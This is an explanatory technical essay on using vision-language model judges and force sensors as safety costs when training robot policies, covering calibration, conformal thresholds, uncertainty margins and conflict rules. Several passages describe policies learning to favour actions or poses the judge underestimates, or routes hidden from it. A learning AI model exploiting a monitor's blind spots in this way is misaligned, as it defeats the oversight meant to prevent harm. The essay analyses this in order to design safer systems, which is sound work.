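Calibration with one rising curve changes the scale of the scores but not their order, so a harmless frame that the judge rates above a dangerous one stays above it. Tayal and Nambi collect such misordered pairs and use a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to generate a new rating that would have put the two frames in the right order. They add the most frequent of these ratings to the rubric.

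For the TurtleBot, 30 pairs led to two new ratings: how close the robot is to the obstacle's edge, and how far the obstacle overlaps the robot's position in the image. The table shows the AUC on frames shortly before contact, for two sizes of judge:

| Judge | Five ratings | Seven ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.512 | 0.608 |

The smaller model gave all five ratings the same value within a frame, so splitting the question into parts did not help. Tayal and Nambi conclude that models below eight billion parameters are too small for these rare frames. But the test used only 160 frames, and if half were unsafe, even a useless score would often land between 0.41 and 0.59.

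The difference between the judges had little effect on the trained policies. The TurtleBot policy had a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59 with the 2B model as judge, compared with 0.54 and 6.90 with the 8B model. The larger judge's advantage was clearer when Tayal and Nambi changed the lighting, with a cost of 5.70 compared with 7.60 for the smaller judge. A policy can apparently learn a good deal from a judge whose accuracy is close to chance just before contact, perhaps because the judge is more accurate at other times or because the gate and the reward account for most of what the policy learns.

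Both new ratings largely repeat the existing ratings for closeness and contact, so the share of the total weight on closeness and contact rises from 10/19 to 19/28. In the house, the larger model again proposed two ratings about obstacles. On the desk, this process would list a frame of water above the laptop as a mistake to correct if the episode had no impact.

### Corrections that depend on the situation

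A single curve applies the same correction to every frame with the same score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which concerns judges of text, uses a more flexible method. It fits the curve with isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls, including one that stays flat and then jumps. It also uses response length as an input, because language-model judges often favour longer answers. For a robot, a similar input might be how much of the gripper the camera can see.

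Measurements can also replace hand-picked weights. *PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 rate terrain for an off-road vehicle from laser scans and compared the ratings with measured power use, vibration and wheel slip. The ratings explained 74%, 67% and 57% of the variation in these measurements, and the weights of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29 follow the same proportions. Such weights reflect how well the judge predicts each quantity, not how harmful each one is. Wheel slip gets the lowest weight even if it strands the vehicle, and a hazard that no instrument measures gets no weight.

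Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-VLM*, let the correction vary with the object. They asked a vision-language model whether a humanoid robot could push an obstacle out of its way, and they simulated about 20,000 pushes to find out. The corrected estimate is

P(success) = σ(z + Δ),

where z comes from the model's own answer and Δ is a learned correction based on the object's mass, friction, size and material. When the simulated pushes include few similar objects, Δ shrinks towards zero and the model's original estimate stands.

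In simulation, the correction reduced the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.276 to 0.219. Without it, the predictions were worse than answering 50% every time, which gives an error of 0.25. On 68 real objects that the robot tried to push, the correction raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.77. On 15 objects with wheels or too heavy to move, the ranking was perfect both with and without the correction.

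This experiment concerned pushing, not safety, but a designer could also keep a safety judge's original output where outcome data are scarce. That alone would not preserve the warning about carrying water over the laptop. The robot would soon collect many episodes in which it did this without an impact, giving the correction enough data to cancel the warning. The designer still has to specify which harms the outcomes cover.

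### Predicting contact without a judge

*SafeDojo* gains foresight from simulated contact data and needs no semantic judge. Its policy practises inside a learned video simulator, or world model, and training works as follows:

1. The policy proposes sequences of eight actions, and the world model generates the eight frames that would follow each one.
2. A classifier scores the generated frames for task success.
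3. The network that predicts contact, called the safety head, gives a probability for each of the eight steps.
4. Training compares 16 attempts from the same starting point and adjusts the policy, with one multiplier for the contact cost.

The safety head uses the world model's internal representation of the current scene together with the proposed actions, so it can give the same picture a low risk if the arm is about to retreat and a high risk if it is about to advance. ShieldVLA's critic can do this too, but its judge cannot because it receives only the frame. The safety head also avoids assigning blame to whole episodes, because the simulator's contact log labels every step.

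For each group of four tasks, the world model and the safety head learned from 1,500 recorded simulator runs, half of them with collisions. Policy training caused no further collisions outside the world model. By comparison, training one policy with SafeVLA's method involved 4,282 unsafe runs.

The table shows how often each policy completed its task without touching an obstacle. All the policies trained with obstacles near the target object. In the second test the obstacles stood farther away, in the arm's path. WMPO and WoVR also train inside world models but have no safety cost.

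| Method | Obstacle near target | Obstacle in path | Real Franka arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0% | 43.4% | 10% |
| SafeVLA's method | 45.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
| WMPO | 44.9% | 46.1% | 18% |
| WoVR | 37.6% | 44.0% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% | 70% |

In the second test, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA's method is about one run in 800. Its lead on real arms is large, with 35 successes in 50 trials against 18, although each task had only 10 trials. Before these trials, the policies were trained on 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, and training required no real robot collisions. On one simulated task, removing the safety head lowered safe success from 48% to 38%, so the world model alone does not explain the result.

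When the safety head also received the generated future frames, safe success on that task rose to 50%, but overall task success fell from 60% to 58%, perhaps because errors in the generated video add noise. A later system, *WAtcher* (2026), uses generated frames to score the risk of each candidate action sequence.

Predicted contact probabilities need calibration too. The safety head's AUC on held-out data was between 0.91 and 0.97, but AUC measures ranking, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. On the first simulated task, the final policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half its budget of 0.2, yet it touched the obstacle in 28% of test runs. At that collision rate, perfect predictions could have given a cost as high as 0.28, which is over budget. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) addresses this kind of error by including calibration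 in the training objective for its risk predictions.

SafeDojo's yes-or-no contact labels don't record force. Replacing them with measured forces could fix this, since the network would then predict how hard the arm is about to hit something. The danger of holding water above a laptop wouldn't show up in those forces, so it would still need a rule or a judge.

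## Should an uncertain judge charge more?

Calibration can make a judge's scores correct on average, but a single score may still be far off. Suppose three vision-language models look at a gripper reaching behind a bottle and give calibrated probabilities of harmful contact of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35. Their mean p is 0.20, and their standard deviation σ, which measures the spread, is 0.15. The training code needs one cost for the step and has at least six ways to get it:

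| Rule | Cost of the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the expected violation | p | 0.20 |
| Charge an upper bound | p + kσ | 0.50, with k = 2 |
| Take the worst of several judges | max(p₁, p₂, p₃) | 0.35 |
| Apply a calibrated threshold t | 1 if p ≥ t, otherwise 0 | 1, with t = 0.12 |
| Discount the uncertain score | (1 − u)p, where u rises from 0 to 1 with uncertainty | 0.10, with u = 0.5 |
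| Ask for another view | A new estimate if σ exceeds a limit | Depends on the view |

The same picture can therefore cost anything from 0.10 to 1.

### How errors add up over an episode

An episode of 100 such steps has an expected cost of 100 × 0.20 = 20, so the policy passes with a budget of 25. Charging two standard deviations at every step gives 100 × 0.50 = 50, twice the budget.

The higher figure assumes that the judge could underestimate every step at once. If its errors are independent, most of them cancel. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √100 = 1.5, and two of those bring the bound for the episode to only 23. In general, if the errors at any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the bound for n steps is

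np + kσ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation ρ | Margin | Bound for the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 23.0 |
| 0.018 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 29.9 |
| 0.5 | 21.3 | 41.3 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 |

A correlation of 0.018 is enough to eliminate the margin between 20 and 25. Frames from one episode share the same lighting, camera angle and objects, so the true correlation is probably much higher. The published tests of robot judges described earlier include error rates but not this correlation.

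A designer can measure the correlation's effect without estimating the correlation itself, by comparing the judge's total for each labelled episode with the true total. If the errors in those totals have a standard deviation of 6, the two-deviation bound is 32, whatever the pattern of errors within the episode. Subtracting 12 from the budget once is then simpler than adding a margin at every step.

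Training also favors actions that the judge underestimates, because it rewards low-cost actions. Suppose four routes are equally risky, with a true probability of 0.20 per step, and the judge has a fixed error on each route with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of the four scores will average about 0.05. A policy that takes that route appears to cost about 5 per episode but actually costs 20. This is perhaps the best reason for some caution even when the judge has no bias overall. It is also a reason to recalibrate on episodes from the current policy, since the original calibration data came from a policy that had not yet learned to favor the actions the judge underestimates.

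### Avoiding what the judge cannot see

Adding the same margin m to every step teaches the policy nothing about which steps are dangerous. Over n steps the constraint C + nm ≤ d becomes

C ≤ d − nm,

which is the old constraint with a smaller budget. With a margin of 0.05, the budget of 25 falls to 20. With 0.30, it falls to −5, which no policy can meet. If episodes vary in length, the margin also penalizes slow work, and the robot may start to rush.

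A margin that depends on the scene can change which action looks best:

| | Expected violation p | Spread σ | p + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open route, contact visible | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Route behind a shelf, contact hidden | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The hidden route has half the expected violation of the visible one. Its cost is twice as high under the upper bound, so training pushes the robot onto the more dangerous route because it is more visible to the judge. Plug insertion has no visible alternative, so a large enough margin on hidden contact effectively penalizes inserting plugs.

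The policy might learn to tilt the robot's wrist so that the camera sees the contact, which is useful. It might also learn poses that the models confidently misjudge. A scene-dependent margin rewards agreement among the judges, and we need labelled outcomes to check whether they are accurate when they agree.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

The right response depends on why the judge is uncertain. A model may give erratic scores for a new type of gripper because its training data contained few examples. More labelled clips would reduce that uncertainty, which researchers call epistemic. But more clips from the same camera would not help with plugs that look the same whether they slide or jam. If half of them jam, 0.5 is the correct probability of a jam given the image.

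Chance in the outcome is a separate case, and it doesn't justify charging more because a budget on expected cost already counts it correctly. If a step carries a known 20% risk of a spill, the outcome is 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Charging p + 2σ would then give 1.0, as if a spill were certain. A designer who cares about bad episodes should set a tail limit instead of inflating the charge for each step.

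Spread between models mostly measures what the models don't know. If three judges all answer 0.5 about the plug, σ is zero even though the outcome is as uncertain as it could be. *BCPPO* (2026) trains several cost critics on different samples of the data and warns that their disagreement neither proves an action unsafe nor captures irreducible randomness. It penalizes only the disagreement because the ordinary constraint already includes the mean prediction, and adding the mean again would count it twice.

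### Conservative critics

Several recent methods build caution into the critic instead of the judge's score. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which trains policies from recorded data, uses the upper bound

Q(s, a) = mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation,

where Q(s, a) is the predicted future cost of action a in state s. The paper explains why costs need this more than rewards do. A reward critic can be wrong by 10 units everywhere and still rank the actions correctly. Training compares a cost prediction with a budget, so a prediction that is 10 units too low can make an unsafe policy pass. The price is a smaller set of policies that count as safe.

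*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest prediction from any of its critics, so that one critic's underestimate can't make an action look safe. HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, had the largest prediction errors of the paper's simulated tasks, and the agent also behaved more conservatively there.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the same caution to the robot's physics. They sample several models of how the robot might move and require the policy to satisfy the constraints under all of them. They tested this in simulation and on real robots.

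None of these methods checks whether the judge's scores are correct. If the judge gives every jammed plug a score of 0.1, five critics trained on those scores will soon all predict a low cost for jammed plugs, and neither their spread nor their maximum will reveal the error. Conservative critics protect against poor predictions of the judge's future scores, but protecting against wrong scores requires other evidence, such as force sensor readings.

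### Thresholds with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a score of unknown quality into a decision with a known error rate. It needs labelled examples but makes no assumption about how the judge works. To catch at least 90% of unsafe clips, the procedure is:

1. Collect n clips that people or instruments have labelled unsafe, and record the judge's danger score p for each.
2. Compute 1 − p for each clip, so that a high value marks a danger the judge nearly missed.
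3. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take number k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm for any new clip whose 1 − p is no higher than that value.

With 19 unsafe clips, k is 18. If the two lowest danger scores among them are 0.08 and 0.12, the threshold is 0.12. With only 8 unsafe clips, k would be 9, which is more than the number of clips, so the rule must flag everything. This matters for rare harms, such as a spill into a laptop, because there may be few unsafe clips of them.

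The guarantee requires that new clips come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also says nothing about false alarms, and these can be very common. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured both rates in a driving simulator. A vision-language model saw the road with the car's planned path drawn on it and judged whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. The target was to flag 90% of the unsafe paths. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results on 15,321 frames from unfamiliar scenarios were:

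| Rule | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| One conformal threshold for unsafe paths | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Threshold adapted to similar scenes | 89.6% | 51.8% |

Both conformal rules used a score that a small classifier computed from the model's internal state. When Marques and colleagues used the model's own scores with adapted thresholds, the rule flagged 99.2% of the unsafe paths but also 95.6% of the safe ones. The single threshold missed its 90% target, probably because the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios. During training, a policy's behavior also keeps moving away from the calibration data.

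The adapted rule would be nearly unusable as a training cost. The test set had 12,832 safe frames and 2,489 unsafe ones, so about 6,650 alarms were false and 2,230 were correct. A 100-frame episode with no unsafe frames would accumulate a cost of about 52.

The method also applies a threshold to the "safe" label, and it could rule out neither label for 37.6% of all frames. These ambiguous frames made up about two thirds of the alarms. Marques and colleagues suggest responding to them separately. On the desk, the code could charge the frames where only "unsafe" remained and have a second camera or a person check the ambiguous ones.

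A guarantee for single steps does not carry over to whole episodes. If a rule covers each of 100 steps with a probability of 90% and the errors are independent, the chance that it covers all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the steps all fail together, the chance is 90%. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), which studies robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, avoids having to know which case applies by calibrating on the worst step score in each episode. A threshold that covers the worst step covers all the others, however strongly the steps depend on each other.

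Across 300 random splits of the same data, the average share of fully covered episodes differed from the target by at most 0.0017. Coverage fell below the target in tests in unfamiliar buildings. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) also calibrates on the worst moment, for a robot that might spill a bottle. A learned simulator predicts the outcome of the next few actions, and a backup controller takes over if the highest predicted spill probability reaches the threshold.

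### A cautious cost from a language description

When there are no unsafe examples to calibrate on, a designer may have to build caution into the cost itself. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with PROCO, a method that learns only from recordings of safe behaviour and uses up to 100 unsafe samples for checking. Such recordings can be misleading. If an operator stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the last recorded state is safe, although the robot would have crashed a moment later.

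PROCO gives a language model a description of the constraint and asks for a cost function in code that is deliberately stricter. It then tests the code on the recordings and sends back corrections until the code catches all the unsafe samples and flags between 10 and 30% of the safe ones. In one task, a simulated robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The language model needed three attempts:

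| Attempt | Hazard distance | Pillar distance | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2%, too few |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40%, too many |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

In a walking task, the recorded state contained only the speed at the end of each step, so it missed some violations during the step. A 5% margin below the speed limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples and a 10% margin caught 99. The language model then raised the margin to 15%. Caution here compensates for missing data, as it would with a camera that misses brief contacts.

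The method also learns five models of how the robot moves and uses them to simulate short continuations of the recorded episodes. A simulated step gets a cost of 1 if any of the five models predicts an unsafe state. As in ShieldVLA, a critic then learns to predict the worst future violation, but here it uses the most pessimistic of the five predictions.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 simulated navigation and movement tasks. In the table, a cost of 1 is the safety limit, and rewards of 0 and 1 correspond to the lowest and highest returns in the recordings:

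| Base method | Alone: reward, cost, safe tasks | With PROCO: reward, cost, safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38, 6.99, 2 of 17 | 0.19, 1.44, 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38, 4.96, 1 of 17 | 0.11, 0.69, 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50, 10.70, 0 of 17 | 0.14, 0.60, 15 of 17 |

The costs fell a great deal, but so did the rewards. In 7 of the 15 tasks where FISOR with PROCO was safe, its reward was below 0.1, so some of these policies may have been safe because they did very little. The unsafe policies earned some of their rewards by breaking the constraint, so those rewards are not a fair target. In another test, with a four-legged robot walking in a circle, PROCO performed about as well as a version of FISOR that had learned from many unsafe examples.

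Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues stopped asking the language model for a stricter cost function, and also when they removed the checks against data. Asking the model to be careful was therefore not enough without a measured target for caution. All these cost functions used radar or speed readings, not images or force. A designer could set a similar target for a visual judge, such as flagging 10 to 30% of harmless desk frames, but the budget would have to allow for those false alarms.

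### Discounting praise, blame and old verdicts

Whether it is cautious to discount an uncertain score depends on whether the score is a bonus or a warning. If the judge awards a bonus for safe-looking behaviour, discounting it means the robot loses some reward but does no other harm. Tetteh and Fleming's confidence gate is of this kind, since it scales only CLIP's reward bonus. Discounting a warning, however, reduces the penalty for danger. Suppose a hidden contact has a danger score of 0.6 with uncertainty u = 0.8, and a visible one has a score of 0.2 with u = 0.1. Multiplying each score by 1 − u gives a cost of 0.12 for the hidden contact and 0.18 for the visible one, so training favours the hidden contact even though its danger score is higher.

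A safer version moves an uncertain score towards a typical value p₀ instead of towards zero:

(1 − u)p + u p₀.

When p₀ is 0.3 and u is 0.5, a reassuring score of 0.05 rises to about 0.18, and an alarming score of 0.6 falls to 0.45.

In August 2026, the developers of a safety filter for a Niryo NED3 Pro, a small tabletop arm, described a rule of this form in which the uncertainty comes from age. A vision-language model looks for human hands in the camera image. Between its verdicts the scene can change, so the filter lets the last verdict fade. If p₁ is the belief that the obstacle is a person just after a verdict, the belief after a time Δ is

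p(Δ) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)e^(−Δ/T),

where p₀ is a cautious default and T sets how fast the verdict fades. The arm must keep a distance from the obstacle's centre of

R = obstacle radius + fixed clearance + reaction allowance + p(Δ) × D + buffer.

D is the extra distance the arm keeps from a person, 48 mm on the real arm. With illustrative values of 0.8 for p₀ and one second for T, a belief of 0.1 that a person is present, following an "object" verdict, adds 5 mm. If no new verdict arrives, the added distance grows to 18 mm after half a second and 34 mm after two seconds. The arm stops if the belief passes a set level. The default belief, p₀, is above that level, so the arm also stops eventually if no new verdict arrives.

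The developers compared this age-aware rule with always assuming a person and with trusting the latest verdict however old it was. They ran 250 random versions of each scenario in a simplified simulation that treated the tool as a moving point. When an ordinary object stayed on the path, the age-aware rule delivered every time, while always assuming a person prevented every delivery. When an object turned into a person between verdicts and later left, the safest rule was to always assume a person, because waiting carried no penalty. The age-aware rule performed more like trusting the latest verdict. It was significantly safer than trusting the latest verdict when neither rule had a buffer, but giving both the same buffer removed this advantage, apparently because a wider berth kept the tool near the obstacle for longer.

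The physical trials were few:

| Rule | Result on the arm |
|---|---|
| Always assume a person | Never moved while the obstacle was there, and never delivered when the box stayed in place |
| Trust the latest verdict | Delivered in all 6 runs, but the tool entered the detected outline of the obstacle in one |
| Let the verdict age | Delivered in 2 of 3 runs and never entered the outline |

In the third age-aware run, the box was too close to the destination, so the arm stopped as designed. These trials don't isolate the effect of the ageing rule, because only the age-aware filter had a 12 mm buffer and the one intrusion happened after the camera had lost track of the obstacle for four control steps. But the filter visibly adapted in one run, keeping the arm 158 mm away after a "human" verdict and 56 mm away after a fresh "object" verdict.

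The developers also derived a condition under which the arm would always keep its protective distance from a person. With these settings, the belief would have to be at least 1 − 12/48 = 0.75 whenever a person was present, but a mistaken "object" verdict drops it to about 0.04. Covering that error would take a 46 mm buffer. The software also counted an unreadable answer from the model as zero hands, which means "safe", so a rule for uncertain verdicts has to cover missing ones too.

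This filter corrects movements at run time and does not train a policy, so a high default p₀ only slows the arm until the next verdict. In training, the cost accumulates over the episode. With one verdict per second and the illustrative numbers above, the average charge between "object" verdicts would be about 0.36 per step, or 143 over a 400-step desk episode. For training, p₀ should probably be the measured frequency of violations, and scoring the recorded frames afterwards avoids most of the problem.

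### More judges or another view

A panel of judges is an obvious way to reduce uncertainty, but its value depends on correlation in the same way as the episode total. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The judges tested compared pairs of text answers, not robot images. Ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right more than 90% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models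 were worth about two independent ones on questions of textual logic. On one dataset, the nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, although independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together.

These correlations limit what the worst-of-several rule can achieve. Suppose three judges each miss 44% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of harmless frames, roughly the rates of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 measured against the contact log. If their errors are independent, flagging a frame whenever any judge flags it misses only 8.5% of violations but wrongly flags 14% of harmless frames. If their errors are identical, the rates stay at 44% and 5%, and the second and third judges add nothing. Real panels fall somewhere in between, probably closer to the identical case when the contact is hidden, because all three models receive the same picture of the back of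 a gripper.

Another view can help more than another model. For two equally good estimates, the standard deviation of their average is

σ√((1 + ρ)/2).

Adding a second model that sees the same image reduces σ only from 0.15 to 0.146 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Adding a second camera with independent errors reduces it to 0.106. The wrist sensor might reduce it further where measuring force can answer the question.

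Extra views take time or hardware, so the code should request them selectively. Feliren and colleagues let the robot ask for help when more than a chosen number of actions remain plausible. Similarly, the desk robot could request another view when the conformal test leaves both "safe" and "unsafe" as possible labels for a frame. In simulation, an extra view takes almost no time or hardware, since the code can render the scene again from any angle.

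### The case against caution

Every form of caution described here can make a robot do nothing. The Niryo arm that assumed a person was present stood still, several PROCO policies earned almost no reward, and the calibrated driving monitor flagged half of all safe paths. Such a robot has a good safety record only because the designer didn't count undone work in it. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if the arm is holding a full glass above the laptop.

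One reply is to require a minimum delivery rate, like the success requirement that Roy and colleagues added for their game character. Another is to relax the safety rule when it can't be satisfied. *CAPSULE* (2026) keeps a conservative margin for errors in its learned model of the robot, but permits a limited violation if no next state satisfies the rule. With the glass above the laptop, this would let the arm finish crossing.

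Raising the cost when judges are uncertain can also prolong their uncertainty. If a high cost keeps the policy away from hidden contacts, training collects no outcomes for them, so the judges keep disagreeing and the cost stays high. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by exploring optimistically while keeping a strict limit on the worst outcomes. It was tested on one simulated navigation task with two cost critics and a limit of 10 on the worst half of outcomes. The optimistic method averaged 9.9 on that measure, compared with 15.5 for an ordinary risk-averse method, and earned slightly more reward. With a limit on the worst quarter, both methods exceeded 10, and the optimistic one earned less reward. Each average comes from four training runs, and the differences in reward are within the variation between runs.

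Where mistakes do little harm, the designer can go further and seek out the confusing scenes. A simulator can run a thousand plug insertions behind the gripper, record the contact forces and use them to correct the judge. The margin should then shrink as the labels accumulate. Xue and colleagues found that caution became less valuable when they gave FISOR more unsafe data. Adding PROCO made the policy much safer when there were few unsafe examples. With the full set, it still reduced cost but also lowered FISOR's reward.

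## Which signal should prevail in a conflict

Even a well-calibrated judge will sometimes raise an alarm while the measured force stays normal, or miss an event that the sensor registers. The training code therefore needs a rule for when to penalize the policy, and the deployed robot needs one for when to stop the arm.

Four conflicts on the desk are useful for comparing rules:

- The arm carries a glass of water over the laptop. The judge raises an alarm, but the force is normal.
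- The fingers squeeze a glass with 40 N, twice its limit. Fingertip sensors register this, but the hand blocks the camera's view and the judge raises no alarm.
- The gripper brushes a bottle with 2 N and the bottle stays where it is. The judge raises an alarm.
- The arm hits a shelf hard. The judge raises an alarm, but a broken cable keeps the force reading at zero.

Training should charge the policy for everything on this list except the brush against the bottle.

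### Five rules

| Rule | Water over laptop | Hidden hard grip | Harmless touch | Dead force sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Charge | Charge | No charge | Charge |
| The measurement always wins | No charge | Charge | No charge | No charge |
| The judge always wins | Charge | No charge | Charge | Charge |
| Either alarm suffices | Charge | Charge | Charge | Charge |
| Fixed order, force first | Charge if force allows | Charge | Charge if force allows | Charge if force allows |
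| Each signal rules on the harms it can observe | Charge | Charge | No charge | No charge |

There are good reasons to let the measurement prevail. Engineers can check a force sensor against a known weight, and a misleading status message doesn't change its reading. Judges also do badly on contact. Even the best of the eleven judges tested against a contact log missed 44% of violations.

A normal force reading is no evidence about the risk from water. Brunke and colleagues tested a similar case on a real, remotely operated arm that held a cup of water, with a laptop and books on the table. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one constraint in 59.4% of time steps. A filter that enforced only geometric constraints, such as avoiding collisions, lowered this to 41.9%. Adding the language model's constraints lowered it to zero, although that figure excludes violations of any constraint the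 model failed to generate.

The judge's cost should generally prevail when harm depends on what the force acts on, since a force reading doesn't identify the object. A judge can also expose an impossible reading, such as zero force while a shelf visibly shakes. It doesn't have this advantage when the gripper blocks its view of the contact.

Accepting either alarm makes sense when a missed harm is much worse than a wrong charge. If one detector misses 20% of harms, the other misses 5%, and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But false alarms become more common, with rates of 10% and 2% combining to 11.8%. If a sensor failed by reading too high, this rule would also charge the policy at every step.

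Under a fixed order, training first meets the force budget and then lowers the judge's cost as far as that budget allows. The designer therefore decides in advance which signal takes priority if the only route around the laptop ends in a hard landing.

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, use a fixed order at run time in E²-CARE, a system for robots that feed, bathe and groom people. Its predefined hard constraints include keeping the robot at least 10 cm from a person while it cuts with a knife. A language model writes soft constraints, such as not blocking someone's view of the television. The controller chooses the joint velocities u that minimise

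‖u − u_cmd‖² + Σᵢ sᵢ²,

where u_cmd is the original command and sᵢ is the amount by which the controller relaxes soft constraint i. Hard constraints have no such term, so the controller can't relax them.

In eight simulated care scenarios, E²-CARE satisfied all its constraints in 66 to 96% of time steps. The filter from Brunke and colleagues, which treats the generated spatial constraints as hard, did so in 43 to 72%. It often stopped at false barriers generated by the language model. This fits Brunke and colleagues' own test, in which the model found 99% of the true constraints but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. E²-CARE also uses a more detailed map of the scene, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of ranking.

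A fixed order can rank a serious danger too low. If only the language model detects that hot soup is above someone's lap, that warning could end up among the constraints the controller may relax.

Most of these errors go away if each signal prevails only on the harms it can observe. The wrist sensor can then override an alarm about a hard impact but not one about a spill. This rule fails on the dead sensor because the code still treats its readings as evidence about impacts, so the code must also check that the sensor works. For example, when the arm lifts a 0.3 kg glass, the wrist reading should change by about 3 N. If it doesn't, the code should keep the judge's alarm. With this check, the rule gives the right answer in all four conflicts.

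### When only the judge raises an alarm

A worked example shows how much sensor coverage matters. Suppose harm occurs in 1% of moments. The judge raises an alarm in 80% of the harmful moments and 10% of the harmless ones. The sensor covers this harm, misses 5% of it and raises false alarms in 2% of harmless moments. If their errors are independent, 100,000 moments divide as follows:

| Judge | Sensor | Harmful moments | Harmless moments | Probability of harm |
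|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 760 | 198 | 79% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 40 | 9,702 | 0.4% |
| No alarm | Alarm | 190 | 1,782 | 9.6% |
| No alarm | No alarm | 10 | 87,318 | 0.01% |

Without a sensor, a judge's alarm would mean a 7.5% probability of harm (800 of 10,700 alarms). The sensor's silence lowers this to 0.4%, which is less than the 1% that applied before either signal arrived. In terms of odds, the calculation is

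(1/99) × (0.80/0.10) × (0.05/0.98) ≈ 0.0041.

The factors are the prior odds of harm, the evidence from the judge's alarm and the evidence from the sensor's silence.

If the harm is a spill, the force reading is equally likely to be normal whether or not water reaches the laptop, so the last factor is 1 and the probability stays at 7.5%. The same alarm and normal reading therefore imply a risk about 18 times as high for a spill as for an impact.

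Another reason for the judge to name the harm is that the probability of harm when the sensor is silent depends on the type of harm. Suppose half the judge's alarms concern impacts and half concern water, but it gives only a single danger score. When the sensor is silent, the code would have to use a probability of about 4% for both, which is ten times too high for an impact and about half the right figure for water.

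The calculation assumes that the two signals make independent errors, in both harmful and harmless moments. This assumption fails if the judge copies the force reading or if one misidentified object causes errors in both signals. Both signals can also miss a very brief contact that falls between camera frames and between stored force readings.

Dependence between the two signals matters much more when both raise an alarm than when only the judge does. After a lone judge alarm, the probability of harm stays between 0 and 0.6% for any dependence consistent with the assumed error rates, provided the sensor covers the harm. After two alarms, the probability would fall from 79% to 28% if every false alarm from the sensor coincided with one from the judge.

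Conflicts are also a slow way to discover a dead sensor, because most of the judge's alarms are false. If the chance of a dead sensor starts at 1 in 1,000, a dead sensor becomes as likely as a working one only after about 74 judge alarms without a sensor alarm, whereas lifting a glass exposes the fault immediately.

### The cost of a wrong stop

A probability of harm does not by itself determine whether the robot should stop. Let p be that probability, M the cost of a missed harm and S the cost of a wrong stop. Continuing has an expected cost of pM, while stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S. The robot should stop when

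p > S / (S + M).

If a wrong stop wastes $1 of time, the thresholds might be:

| Harm | Cost if missed | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Broken glass | $5 | 16.7% |
| Ruined laptop | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Injury | $100,000 | 0.001% |

With the error rates above, the robot should stop to save a glass only if both signals raise an alarm. For water over the laptop, one alarm is enough reason to stop, but even a 1% risk of a spill exceeds the threshold, so the robot should take another route without waiting for an alarm.

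Even when neither signal raises an alarm, the risk of injury is more than ten times the threshold. No rule for combining these alarms would make the robot safe enough to work near people. The designer would have to reduce the risk in some other way, perhaps with a slower arm or padding.

The formula assumes that stopping prevents the harm and causes none. If stopping prevents only half of the injuries, the designer should halve M. If stopping can itself hurt someone, the designer should include that harm in S. Enough wrong stops also make the task fail. *From Words to Safety* (2025), a robot navigation paper, counts two such failures separately. In one, overcautious perception marks too much space as unsafe. In the other, a safety filter keeps overriding the policy although a usable path exists. The paper records both as timeouts, so a collision count would not include them.

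### Tasks that need force

Some tasks cannot succeed without a force that would be a fault elsewhere. Wiping a whiteboard is a mild example. Many robot arms behave like a spring between their target position and their actual position, with a force of

F = K × d,

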